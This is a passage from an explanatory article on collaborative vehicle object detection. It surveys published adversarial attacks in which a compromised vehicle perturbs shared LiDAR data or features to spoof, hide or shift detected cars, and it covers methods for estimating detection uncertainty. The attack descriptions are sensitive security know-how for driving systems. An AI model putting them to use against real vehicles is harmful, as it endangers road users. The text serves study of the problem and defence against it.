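# Adversarial attacks on collaborative object detection and the reliability of its uncertainty estimates

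## How vehicles detect objects together and what the uncertainty of a detection means

Collaborative object detection combines data from several vehicles, roadside units or robots to detect objects. Each participant, or agent, has its own sensors and sends part of their data over a radio link. The agent that receives the messages and acts on the result is the ego agent. Collaboration helps because a single vehicle has only one viewpoint and may miss a car that is behind a truck or so far away that few laser pulses return from it. But a compromised agent can send false data over the same link, causing the ego agent to miss a real car or detect one on an empty stretch of road. Some detectors also estimate how uncertain each detection is, and planning software can use that estimate to decide how much room to leave. An attack may damage the accuracy of the detections or the reliability of the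 uncertainty estimates, which are separate properties.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A truck in the opposite left-turn lane hides another car that is coming straight on, but vehicles elsewhere at the junction can see that car and send their data. *COOPERNAUT* (Cui, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) recreated this situation in a driving simulator and trained driving models with and without shared data. Without sharing, the model completed the turn in 40.3% of runs and collided in 55.6%. With sharing, it completed the turn in 80.7% and collided in 18.1%. The test runs were designed to be accident-prone, so these rates do not describe ordinary traffic. The model also outputs throttle, brake and steering directly instead of a list of objects. Even so, the difference suggests how much the outcome can depend on a message that the turning car cannot check with its own sensors.

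### From laser points to a box

The detectors discussed here mostly work on LiDAR data. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the light that comes back. One sweep produces a point cloud, a list of 3D coordinates with no indication of which points belong to a car. Neural networks handle regular grids more easily than lists of points, so the points are first converted to a grid. In *V2X-Sim*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2022) keep the points within 32 m of the vehicle along each horizontal axis and within a 5 m vertical range. They divide that space into cells 0.25 m long and wide and 0.4 m high, and mark each cell 1 if it contains a point and 0 otherwise. The result is a bird's-eye-view map of 256 × 256 × 13 cells, similar to an image with 13 height layers instead of three colour channels. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers the 32 m from the edge of this map to its centre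 in a little over two seconds, so for the left turn the map shows only the end of the car's approach.

An encoder, the first part of the neural network, compresses the map into a coarser grid called a feature map. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of numbers whose meaning comes from training and which a person cannot read directly. In the detectors that Li and colleagues compare, each cell covers 2 m by 2 m of road. Vehicles send each other this feature map in the most common form of collaboration.

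The ego agent then converts each received map to its own coordinates, using the sender's position and heading (the pose) relative to its own. Next, the network fuses the maps cell by cell, either by a fixed rule such as taking the largest value or with learned weights. DiscoNet, an intermediate-fusion detector that appears repeatedly in the literature on uncertainty, learns weights that emphasise the informative regions of each sender's map and suppress the noisy ones. A decoder and a detection head turn the fused map into a list of objects. Each object has a box and a class score, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network's output favours "vehicle" at that place. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a full 3D box by its position (x, y, z), its length, width and height, and its heading angle. Detectors on V2X-Sim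 output flat boxes in the top-down view.

In the left-turn example, the ego agent's own map is empty behind the truck, so the cells that hold the oncoming car, and the evidence for its box, come from the other vehicles. More often, several agents have the same object in view, and sharing adds to the evidence for it. In V2X-Sim, an annotated object has about 184 LiDAR points from a single agent and about 876 from several.

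### What the agents send

Agents can share data at different points along this pipeline. In early fusion, they send raw point clouds, and the ego agent runs the whole pipeline on the merged cloud. In intermediate fusion, each agent runs the encoder and sends its feature map. In late fusion, each agent runs the whole pipeline and sends only the detected boxes, which the ego agent merges with its own.

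Bandwidth largely determines what vehicles share. Cui and colleagues mounted vehicle radios on moving cars and measured 7.2 megabits per second for the cellular type, C-V2X. Uncompressed point clouds at ten sweeps per second would need 60 megabits per second, while the features in their model need 5.1. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, describes intermediate fusion, in which vehicles share features, as the de facto standard in academic benchmarks and real-world systems. This matters for security because software can check whether a finished box has a plausible size, position and heading, but it can't check a feature vector that way.

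### How much collaboration improves detection

Researchers score a detector by comparing its predicted boxes with the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, a predicted box with the right size and heading has an IoU of 0.5 if it sits 1.5 m too far along the lane, and about 0.7 if it sits 0.8 m too far.

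Average precision (AP) condenses the whole list into one number. An evaluator sorts the detections by class score and moves a cut-off down the list. Precision is the share of detections above the cut-off that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that those detections match. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. Class scores affect AP only by setting the order of the detections, so halving every score would leave AP unchanged.

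Many of the results come from two simulated datasets. V2X-Sim has 100 scenes of 20 seconds at intersections, 10,000 frames in all, with two to five connected vehicles and a roadside unit in each scene. *OPV2V* (2021) introduced the other, which covers only vehicle-to-vehicle sharing and has over 70 scenes, 11,464 frames and 232,913 annotated vehicle boxes. Both were made with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that gives the true position of every car without extra work. Simulation also avoids the expense of making real recordings with several equipped vehicles.

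Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving*, measured the gain from collaboration on V2X-Sim as a baseline for their own method. Their detectors without uncertainty outputs reached an AP at IoU 0.5 of 46.50 for a vehicle alone, 66.60 with shared features (DiscoNet) and 69.76 with shared raw data. Sharing features therefore gives most of the benefit of sharing raw data and uses a fraction of the bandwidth. Work on uncertainty and attacks starts from these figures, but newer detectors do better. On DAIR-V2X, a real dataset that pairs LiDAR on a vehicle with LiDAR at the roadside, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *ViCo3D* a rise from 69.79 for a vehicle alone to 82.80 with intermediate fusion.

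These pairs of numbers make the gain look more dependable than it is. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5 by type of fusion. A range covers several intermediate-fusion detectors. The "alone" values for Ren and colleagues are for PointPillars, a standard LiDAR detector that they use as a baseline.

| Source | Dataset | Alone | Late | Intermediate | Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | V2X-Sim (simulated, vehicles only) | 49.90 | 43.99 | 44.02–69.03 | 70.43 |
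| Guo and colleagues | OPV2V (simulated, LiDAR) | – | 96 | 87–96 | 96 |
| Ren and colleagues | V2XSet (simulated) | 64.03 | 83.72 | 84.41–97.21 | – |
| Ren and colleagues | DAIR-V2X (real) | 69.29 | 67.76 | 68.31–82.80 | – |

AP values are not comparable across datasets, but their order within a row is informative. On V2X-Sim, late fusion does worse than no collaboration, which Li and colleagues attribute to false detections that other vehicles pass on. Guo and colleagues found a slight form of the same effect even where late fusion scores well. On average, late fusion added 1.1 boxes per frame in places where there was no object and the ego vehicle alone had detected nothing. Early fusion's average rounded to zero, although both methods have an AP of 96.

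On the real recordings, PointPillars gains nothing at IoU 0.5 from late fusion or simple feature fusion. Late fusion raises its AP from 72.32 to 79.24 at the lenient threshold of 0.3 but lowers it from 59.86 to 49.92 at the stricter threshold of 0.7. The shared boxes probably help to find more cars but put them in slightly wrong places, and Ren and colleagues blame errors in the agents' poses. Collaboration can therefore introduce position errors even without an attack.

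AP also doesn't account for the direction of an error. A box 1 m too near and a box 1 m too far have the same IoU, but the first makes the turning car wait a little longer, while the second may cause a collision. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore evaluates collaborative detectors from the ego vehicle's viewpoint and focuses on the errors that most affect its decisions, such as overestimating the distance to a nearby obstacle.

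### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Suppose the ego agent now has a box for the hidden car, with a class score of 0.9. That score measures the detector's confidence that a vehicle is there, not how accurately the box locates its front bumper, so a detector can give a high score to a car whose position it estimates badly.

A detector with an uncertainty output predicts a distribution for each coordinate or corner of the box, typically a bell curve centred on the predicted position. The curve's standard deviation describes how uncertain the detector is about where an edge of the object, such as a car's bumper, is. Su and colleagues draw this spread as an ellipse around each corner, and the ellipses should be large where the predicted box is far from the object's true position.

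Coverage concerns intervals. From the spread, or by some other method, one can construct an interval for the position of the bumper and then count, over many cases, how often the true position falls inside. That share is the coverage. It belongs to a whole set of cases, and no single detection has a coverage of its own. It also has to go together with the width, because an interval of 100 m would contain the bumper every time and be of no use to anyone. (Conformal prediction, which sizes intervals from errors on held-out data, aims at a chosen coverage directly.)

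These uncertainty estimates describe only the bounding boxes that the detector predicts. If it misses the hidden car entirely, it produces no spread or interval for that car, so a planner that looks only at position uncertainty gets no warning.

The literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives a distant object with sparse LiDAR reflections as an example of high aleatoric uncertainty, and an object of a kind absent from the training data as an example of high epistemic uncertainty. In the left turn, the oncoming car might be far from every sensor, or it might have a shape that was not in the training data. More training data could help with the unfamiliar shape but would not restore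 the missing reflections. Deliberately altered data does not fit neatly into either category.

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 90% of detections with a class score of 0.9 should be real vehicles, and about 95% of intervals with a nominal level of 95% should contain the true value. A poor detector can still be calibrated if its intervals are suitably wide, so calibration does not show that the errors are small.

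Su and colleagues score the predicted spread with the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For each corner, they take the negative logarithm of the probability density that the predicted distribution assigns to the true position, then average over all corners. Lower is better. If a box misses by 1 m, the error penalty is sixteen times larger with a standard deviation of 0.25 m than with one of 1 m, but the wider distribution incurs a separate penalty for its width. NLL therefore penalizes both overconfidence and unnecessarily wide distributions. However, NLL can improve because the spread became more realistic or because the boxes moved closer to the truth, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

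Suppose the detector reports a standard deviation of 0.4 m for the position of the oncoming car along its lane. A planner that keeps two standard deviations of clearance treats the car as if its front were 0.8 m closer than the box indicates, and turns only if the gap is still long enough. If the errors follow a bell curve of the stated width, the true position lies within 0.8 m of the prediction in about 95% of cases. If the real errors are twice as large as stated, this falls to about 68%, although the planner's input is the same. If the stated spread is too wide, the car waits for longer gaps than it needs. Su and colleagues intend their estimates for this kind of use, as input to robust planning and to trajectory prediction that carries the uncertainty forward in time.

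### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the data that an attacker computes in order to cause an error. It differs from noise in being anything but random: a small change, aimed well, can do far more damage than a random one of the same size. In collaborative detection the attacker is a malicious agent, a legitimate participant that somebody has compromised, and in intermediate fusion the thing it changes is its own feature map. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, write the attacker's problem as

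$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(M_0,\, M_v + \delta,\, \{M_j\}_{j \ne v}),\; Y\big)$$

Here $M_0$ is the ego agent's own feature map, $M_v$ is the map the malicious agent would have sent if it were honest, $M_j$ are the maps of the other agents, $f$ is the fusion and decoding steps, and $Y$ is the set of true boxes. $L$ is the detection loss, which training minimizes and the attacker tries to maximize by choosing the perturbation $\delta$.

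The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Fang and colleagues justify it as a way to keep the perturbation imperceptible, but that term suits photographs better than feature maps, because people don't view feature maps. The budget does keep the false message numerically close to a genuine one. However, it is an assumption of the experiment, and the radio link does not prevent a malicious agent from exceeding it.

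Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the standard approach is to approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how a slight change in each number of the message would affect the loss, shifts every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This requires knowing the detector's structure and parameters, which makes it a white-box attack. Fang and colleagues point out that it is natural to assume the attacker has this knowledge here because the vehicles all share the same detector, so whoever takes over one of the cars at the junction also has a copy of the network in the car waiting to turn. In many other areas of security, the same assumption would be generous.

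## How a malicious agent corrupts the shared data

Suppose an attacker has taken over one of the cars at the junction, one that can see the oncoming vehicle behind the truck. The car is still a registered member of the network, so its messages carry valid signatures, and nothing alters them on the way to the car waiting to turn. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, and a signature proves which vehicle sent a message, but neither shows whether the contents match what is on the road. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that the attacker alters the data before the vehicle's software puts it in a protected message.

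In their threat model, the attacker physically controls at least one participating vehicle and can manipulate its sensors, change its software and send any data. The attacker cannot break the encryption or rewrite other agents' messages, and does not control every vehicle around the ego agent, so the ego agent still receives some genuine data. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker, an authenticated participant with compromised software. Running the perception software in a protected area of the processor could in principle prevent the tampering, but Zhang and colleagues consider this hard to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing.

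Most studies also assume white-box access, because the vehicles share one detector. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) expect this sharing because a manufacturer or service provider would typically train one model centrally to keep the vehicles' feature maps compatible. Like every participant, the attacker also receives the other agents' feature maps.

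Time limits the attacker more tightly, because a LiDAR completes a sweep about every 100 ms and the false message has to arrive before the ego agent fuses the data for that sweep. The attacker does not yet have the ego agent's current feature map at that point, so Zhang and colleagues compute the perturbation from the previous sweep and move it along with the target. Their attack on shared features takes 89 ms on average on an in-vehicle computer. Other attacks aim to cause delay. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) slowed collaborative detection on a real vehicle testbed by a factor of more than 90, to over 3 seconds per frame.

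### The attacker's objective

The formula from Fang and colleagues measures the attacker's success against the true boxes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* that an attacker on a real road may not have those boxes. The attacker can use the ego agent's ordinary output instead, so Tao and colleagues score an attack by comparing the ego agent's output after the attack with its output when all messages are honest. Attacks differ mainly in which errors they reward and how far they may change the message.

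Tu and colleagues designed their attack to cause as many detection errors as possible, anywhere in the scene. It is optimized to lower the class score where the detector had found an object, raise it where the detector had found background, and move the remaining boxes away from their original positions. The attack can change each value in the feature map by at most 0.1. Random noise within the same limit had no effect on detection.

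A targeted attack concerns one place. Zhang and colleagues choose a region $b_t$, such as the patch of road where the oncoming car is. For removal, their objective amounts to

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{b} \mathrm{IoU}(b,\, b_t)\, \log(1 - s_b)$$

where $b$ runs over the boxes that the detector proposes after the attack and $s_b$ is the class score of each. A box elsewhere in the scene has an IoU of zero with the target region and drops out of the sum, so the attacker gains nothing by disturbing it. For a box that overlaps the region, the logarithm rises towards zero as the score falls. The sum is therefore largest when no box in the region has a high score. Spoofing uses the same sum with the opposite sign, which rewards a confident box where the road is empty.

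The limits vary just as much. Tao and colleagues allow each feature value to change by up to 1.0, ten times the limit that Tu and colleagues set. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* scales the limit by the ego agent's features, because encoders produce values of different sizes and a change of 0.1 may be large for one and negligible for another. Zhang and colleagues allow a change of any size that keeps the values within the range they measured on ordinary data, but confine it to a 5 m by 5 m square around the target. They argue that a tight limit serves no purpose, since feature values have no explicit spatial meaning that a check could use. Success rates from these studies therefore depend on what each one allowed the attacker to do.

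### Why fusion carries the change into the output

The ego agent's own features are part of the fused map, but they do not overrule the others. If fusion averages the feature maps of $N$ agents, the attacker's change enters the result at a fraction of its size:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(M_0 + (M_v + \delta) + \sum_{j \notin \{0,\,v\}} M_j\Big) = \bar{M} + \frac{\delta}{N}$$

$\bar{M}$ is the average that honest messages would have produced. Averaging divides the attacker's change $\delta$ by the number of agents, so half of it remains with two agents and a sixth with six. The decoder receives only the fused map, which doesn't show what each agent contributed. Because the attacker chose $\delta$ for its effect on the decoder, even the remaining fraction can make the decoder classify a car as background.

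Tu and colleagues tested this on V2VNet, an intermediate-fusion detector that combines messages with a graph neural network, which learns how to pass information between agents. They used real driving logs to simulate what the LiDARs of other vehicles in the scene would have recorded. The table gives AP at IoU 0.7. In the attacked rows, one agent in each group is malicious.

| Fusion | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
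|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with averaging, no attack | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 |
| Plain average, attacked | 0.90 | 12.93 | 41.77 |
| Graph network with averaging, attacked | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| Graph network with median, attacked | 12.80 | 67.70 | 86.30 |

Honest agents dilute the attack, as the formula predicts, but the fusion method also affects how much damage it does. A median limits the influence of a single extreme value, and with six agents it keeps AP at 86.30 under attack. Without an attack, the median lowers AP by about two points. The dilution weakens when malicious agents cooperate. In a group of four, two malicious agents that compute their perturbations jointly reduce AP to 28.31, and three reduce it to 12.07.

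If the network fuses the agents' data by taking the largest value in each cell, a value that the attacker raises above all the others enters the fused data unchanged, however many honest agents there are. A value that the attacker lowers has no effect as long as another agent reports a higher one.

These results depend on the attacker knowing the network. When Tu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a substitute model with the same architecture and training data, AP with two agents fell only from 82.19 to 81.31. Two separately trained networks encode the same road in incompatible ways because training does not determine which number in a feature vector holds which information. When the researchers used intercepted messages to make the substitute's features resemble the real ones, AP fell to 72.45, still far above the 7.55 of the white-box attack.

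Incompatibility gives less protection once vehicles of different makes collaborate, because they then need a common feature format. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* studies this situation with an attacker that trains offline against a substitute for the collaborative detector. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) assumes an attacker that has no white-box access to the target model and cannot test messages on it. It reports attacks that transfer between different detectors on two simulated datasets, OPV2V and V2XSet, and on real recordings from V2V4Real.

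### False points, false features and false boxes

In late fusion, the attacker only has to add a false box to the list of detections it shares. Zhang and colleagues spoofed a vehicle this way in 98.7% of their test scenarios. Removing a vehicle succeeded in 0.3%, because the attacker can leave a car off its own list but cannot delete it from anyone else's. At the junction, though, the compromised car might be the only one that can see behind the truck. It could then hide the oncoming car by not reporting it, which would leave the waiting car with no more information about that car than it would have without collaboration.

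With early fusion, the attacker has to fabricate laser points that obey the physics of the sensor. Each laser direction returns one point, and no point can lie behind a solid surface. To spoof a car, Zhang and colleagues calculate where the attacker's laser beams would have hit one. Removing a real car is less straightforward because the merged cloud still contains the points that honest vehicles measured on it. Replacing the attacker's points on the car with points on the ground worked in only 5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues instead add points from the surface of an artificial shape, which is optimized so that the detector no longer detects a car in the combined points.

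In intermediate fusion, an attacker does not have to follow the physical rules that constrain sensor data, because agents share feature vectors instead. However, simply encoding a false point cloud and sending the resulting features is less effective, because the feature maps from honest agents tend to outweigh them. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from such a forgery and improve it with one PGD step per sweep, carrying each result over to the next sweep.

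They tested these attacks on Adv-OPV2V, a set of simulated scenarios they built from OPV2V, with 300 scenarios each for spoofing and removal. The last column gives the change in AP outside the target region. The untargeted rows are their reproduction of the attack by Tu and colleagues.

| Fusion | Attack | Success at the target | Change in AP elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Spoofing | 86.0% | −0.4 |
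| Early | Removal | 87.3% | −0.5 |
| Intermediate | Spoofing | 90.0% | −2.0 |
| Intermediate | Removal | 99.3% | −3.9 |
| Intermediate | Untargeted, scored as spoofing | 21.7% | −62.8 |
| Intermediate | Untargeted, scored as removal | 14.0% | −61.8 |
| Late | Spoofing | 98.7% | 0 |
| Late | Removal | 0.3% | 0 |

Spoofing counts as a success here if any predicted box overlaps the target region. The spoofed boxes in intermediate fusion had an average IoU of 0.46 with the intended position, so many were visibly out of place. Removal has a stricter test, since it succeeds only if no box overlaps the region. The AP loss outside the target region is larger in intermediate fusion because the convolution layers after fusion mix each cell with its neighbours and spread the change. One detector was difficult to attack by removal because it adds a second stage that fuses proposed boxes, which restores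 some of the protection of late fusion.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded LiDAR data with three equipped vehicles at MCity, a mock town for testing cars, and emulated attacks on the recordings using the driving software Baidu Apollo. In one scenario, a car turns right at a green light while the attacker waits on another road. With early fusion, the attacker made a nonexistent vehicle appear in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped the car to give way to it. With intermediate fusion, the attacker made an obstacle appear directly in front of the turning car in 92% of frames. In another scenario, a parked car pulls out while a vehicle approaches from behind. The early-fusion attack hid that vehicle for the first 45 frames. It failed in the last five, but by then Apollo could not avoid a collision. These are individual cases, but they show that the attacks can work on real LiDAR data and affect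 how real driving software behaves.

Many newer detectors fuse features by attention, which computes a weight for each agent's features from the features themselves. A malicious agent can therefore influence both what it contributes and how much its contribution counts. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents SOMBRA, a removal attack that exploits this. The paper reports 99% success, both against a chosen object and against objects across the scene, with a perturbation strength below 1%. The attacker needs no knowledge of any honest agent except the ego agent.

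Wang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 90% over earlier attacks, which is surprising because the removal attack in the table succeeds in 99.3% of scenarios. Different conditions probably explain this, since they criticize earlier attacks for requiring unnaturally large perturbations and complete knowledge of the participants. According to their published code, *USENIX Security 25' Cycle2-592-Attention-Exploit-Artifact-Evaluation*, the test data is part of OPV2V, so the 99% comes from simulation.

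### Moving a car by half a metre

Making a car vanish or appear creates a large discrepancy between the vehicles' reports, which defences check for. An attacker can hide its errors in areas that the ego agent cannot see, but those areas are often too far away to affect the ego agent's driving. PosePert, the attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), instead leaves a nearby, visible car in the detections and shifts its box slightly.

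Position errors from an attack build up over time. A self-driving system links detections from successive frames into tracks and extends each track to predict where the object is going. If an attack makes a car in the next lane appear up to half a metre closer in each of three frames, the tracker accumulates an error of about 1.4 m. The predictor treats this error as sideways motion and projects it over the next two seconds, which puts the predicted path 3 to 5 m off on average. The ego vehicle may then brake for a lane change that never happens. Shifting an object's bounding box the other way can hide a real obstacle in the ego vehicle's path.

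Shifting a car's detected box slightly is harder than removing it. Honest agents see the car at its true position, and their features usually outweigh false features of ordinary strength. Stronger false features can prevail, but those that are too strong distort the box. A small neural network, trained in advance, corrects the false features for each scene without access to the other agents' current feature maps.

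The attack was run on two datasets: OPV2V, which is simulated, and V2X-Real, which was recorded by real vehicles and roadside sensors. AttFusion was the only detector run on both datasets.

| Result with AttFusion | OPV2V (simulated) | V2X-Real (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved towards the intended position | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| IoU with the intended box above 0.5 | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Predicted path came within 3 m of the ego vehicle | 18.8–50.0% | 6.7–11.1% |

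The first two rows come from tests on single frames with shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, and the third comes from tests on sequences with shifts of at most 0.5 m per frame. The range in the third row depends on what the attacker knows about the ego agent's prediction software. The paper's headline figures, over 90% success in causing detection errors and unsafe behaviour in up to 50% of scenarios, come from the simulated data.

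The attack on the detector works about as well on real recordings as in simulation, but its consequences are much rarer in the real recordings. One likely reason is that the closest predicted approach without an attack averaged about 7 m in the V2X-Real recordings, compared with 4.6 m in the OPV2V simulations, so the same shift less often brought a car within 3 m. The choice of OPV2V cases also favoured the attacker, because the researchers kept only those in which the target started within 10 m of the ego vehicle.

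The 50% is also inferred from predicted motion, because recorded and pre-simulated traffic cannot respond to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues assume that a predicted approach within 3 m would trigger emergency braking. They checked this in a small number of CARLA runs with a car that responded to its own detections. It braked without cause in 9 of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average. In 10 further runs, the attack shifted a stopped vehicle out of the lane. The car braked late in 4 of these, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6.

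An attacker could succeed without knowing the ego agent's software. The attacker behind the 50% result had planned its shifts with a different prediction model from the ego vehicle's. The attack also worked across different encoders in a system that converts all features to a common format. It brought the IoU with the intended box above 0.5 in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when the encoders matched. A common format removes much of the difficulty that Tu and colleagues had found in attacking separately trained networks.

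### What a score averaged over all objects can miss

Tao and colleagues ran several attacks on the simulated Adv-OPV2V scenarios without any defence. The untargeted attack lowered AP at IoU 0.5 by 62.7 points. The targeted attacks lowered it much less but usually succeeded. Spoofing lowered it by 1.9 points and succeeded in 92.4% of cases, and removal lowered it by 3.6 points and succeeded in 98.0%. The team's own spoofing attack, which uses information the agents share to choose where and when to attack, lowered it by 1.8 points and succeeded in 94.3%.

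A targeted attack can be more dangerous than an untargeted one for a car waiting to turn left, even though the untargeted attack is more than thirty times as harmful as targeted spoofing when measured by AP. In the 2023 reproduction by Zhang and colleagues, the untargeted attack produced an average of 56.2 false boxes per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. A driver or a simple plausibility check would notice these errors, and the system could fall back on the car's own sensors. If a targeted attack removes only the oncoming car from the detections, the scene still looks normal, so the waiting car turns into its path.

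The AP loss is small because each OPV2V frame has about 20 annotated vehicles. If a detector finds them all and the attacker removes one, recall falls from 100% to 95%, whether the missing car is about to cross the ego vehicle's path or parked 60 m away. The AP column in the table of fusion types is even less informative about the target because it excludes the attacked region.

Shifting a box may not change AP at all. If the box around a correctly detected car 2 m wide moves sideways by half a metre, its IoU with the true box is 0.6, so it still counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. Yet shifts of this size made the simulated car brake on a clear road. Averages of other quantities can also hide the effect. In one set of PosePert tests on OPV2V, the closest predicted approach fell only from about 4.6 m to 4.4 m on average, but it was below 3 m in 24.5% of the cases.

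The NLL has the same weakness because it is also an average over all boxes. Suppose the detector predicts a standard deviation of 0.4 m for a car's sideways position, and the attacker shifts a previously accurate box sideways by 0.5 m. The penalty for that coordinate rises by about 0.8, but the average over 20 cars rises by only 0.04. A removed car adds nothing to the score, so an evaluation also has to report whether the detector found the attacked object, where it placed the box, and how much uncertainty it predicted.

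## How a collaborative detector estimates its own uncertainty

During training, a detector can compare its boxes with the true positions of the cars and learn which kinds of input tend to go with large errors. It cannot make that comparison on the road, so the methods below use what it learned, in different ways, to estimate a spread for each new box. Researchers tested these methods only with honest agents, so the results show how good the estimates are when nobody tampers with the messages.

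### Learning the size of an error

Direct modelling adds an output to the detector. Besides the value $\hat{y}$ of a box coordinate, the network also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $y$ is the true value and $e = y - \hat{y}$ is the error, training minimizes

$$L(\sigma) = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

This is the NLL of a bell curve without its constant term. The fraction shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, so on its own it would reward the network for claiming unlimited uncertainty. The logarithm grows with $\sigma$ and prevents this. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

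$$\frac{dL}{d\sigma} = -\frac{e^2}{\sigma^3} + \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = |e|$$

The second derivative at that point is $2/e^2$, which is positive, so the loss is smallest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. For an error of 0.5 m, the minimum loss is −0.19. A standard deviation four times too large (2 m) raises the loss to 0.72, while one four times too small (0.125 m) raises it to 5.92. The loss therefore penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution.

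The network predicts $\sigma$ without access to the error $e$, so it gives the same value to inputs it cannot distinguish. Over a group of such inputs, the loss is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared error, so $\sigma$ represents a typical error for that kind of input. A box that looks like an easy case gets a small standard deviation even if it is a metre off.

Predicting a standard deviation also changes how the detector learns positions. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted position is proportional to $e/\sigma^2$, so at the same error $e$, a car with a predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 m produces a gradient 1/25 as large as a car with 0.2 m. This keeps cars that are very hard to locate from dominating the training, but it may also make the detector less accurate on difficult cars. A network that overfits reproduces its training boxes almost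 perfectly, so it learns standard deviations that are too small for new scenes.

Su and colleagues apply direct modelling to the corners of the box. Their detector predicts a 2 × 2 covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$ for each corner, which gives the uncertainty ellipse a direction as well as a size. The loss has the same two parts as before:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} e + \tfrac{1}{2} \log |\hat{\Sigma}|$$

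They treat the corners as independent of each other. With early fusion, this gave a higher AP than predicting each coordinate separately or modelling all corners jointly, but they compared the three options only by AP, which does not measure how well each one describes the errors. Independence is also questionable when the whole box is misplaced, since a box half a metre too far along the lane has all four corners off by that amount. A planner that assumed independence would underestimate the chance of such an error.

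Newer systems still use the loss. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (Hao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for collaborating drones that predicts $s = \log \sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$, so the variance stays positive whatever number the network outputs. For the heading, the system replaces the bell curve with a von Mises distribution, its counterpart for angles, because headings of 359° and 1° differ by only 2°.

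### Running the network several times

Direct modelling mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, because the network learns how noisy each kind of input is. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several networks that fit the training data about equally well. If they place an oncoming car in different positions, the training data were not sufficient to determine where such a car should be.

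Deep ensembles train several networks with the same architecture but different parameters, then measure how far their outputs spread. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, switching off a random selection of its units in each run, and measures the spread over the runs. Both methods require several runs for every LiDAR sweep, which Su and colleagues consider infeasible for real-time collaborative detection.

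*Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested dropout and ensembles offline on V2X-Sim. With DiscoNet as the detector, direct modelling alone had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 222 at IoU 0.5. Dropout lowered it to 52.97 and an ensemble to 46.98. But direct modelling had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), at 0.498 against 0.554 for dropout and 0.518 for the ensemble (lower is better for both measures). The CRPS grows roughly in proportion to a large error, while the NLL grows with the square of the error relative to the predicted spread, so a small number of very overconfident boxes could explain most of the 222.

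The paper attributes that value to overfitting and states that direct modelling overestimates the uncertainty on the test data. Overfitting is plausible, but direct modelling must be underestimating the uncertainty. Overestimating the standard deviation raises the score only logarithmically, so a score in the hundreds has to come from standard deviations that are far too small.

Some newer designs reduce computation by repeating only part of the network. *CoDynTrust* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines direct modelling with dropout in the decoder, so the encoder does not need repeated runs. Each agent estimates the uncertainty of its own detections before fusion and sends it along with its features. On DAIR-V2X with delayed messages, adding the estimates alone raised AP at IoU 0.5 only from 74.19 to 74.20, but using them to scale down uncertain features during fusion raised it to 74.72.

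*Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) uses a small additional network that outputs a distribution over the decoder's weights. The system draws several sets of weights from this distribution and runs the decoder once with each. It labels the cells of a map from camera images instead of drawing boxes. On OPV2V, its stated probabilities were on average closer to the observed frequencies than those of dropout, with a calibration error of 0.0140 compared with 0.0168. But the best dropout setting had a lower, and so better, negative log-likelihood (0.463 compared with 0.505). The method also does not fully separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because it measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rises when the sampled decoders disagree as well as when the data are noisy.

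### Double-M

Su and colleagues wanted an estimate of both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. Their method, Double-M, moves the repetition into training. It combines direct modelling with a moving-block bootstrap, a statistical technique for time series that resamples stretches of consecutive data:
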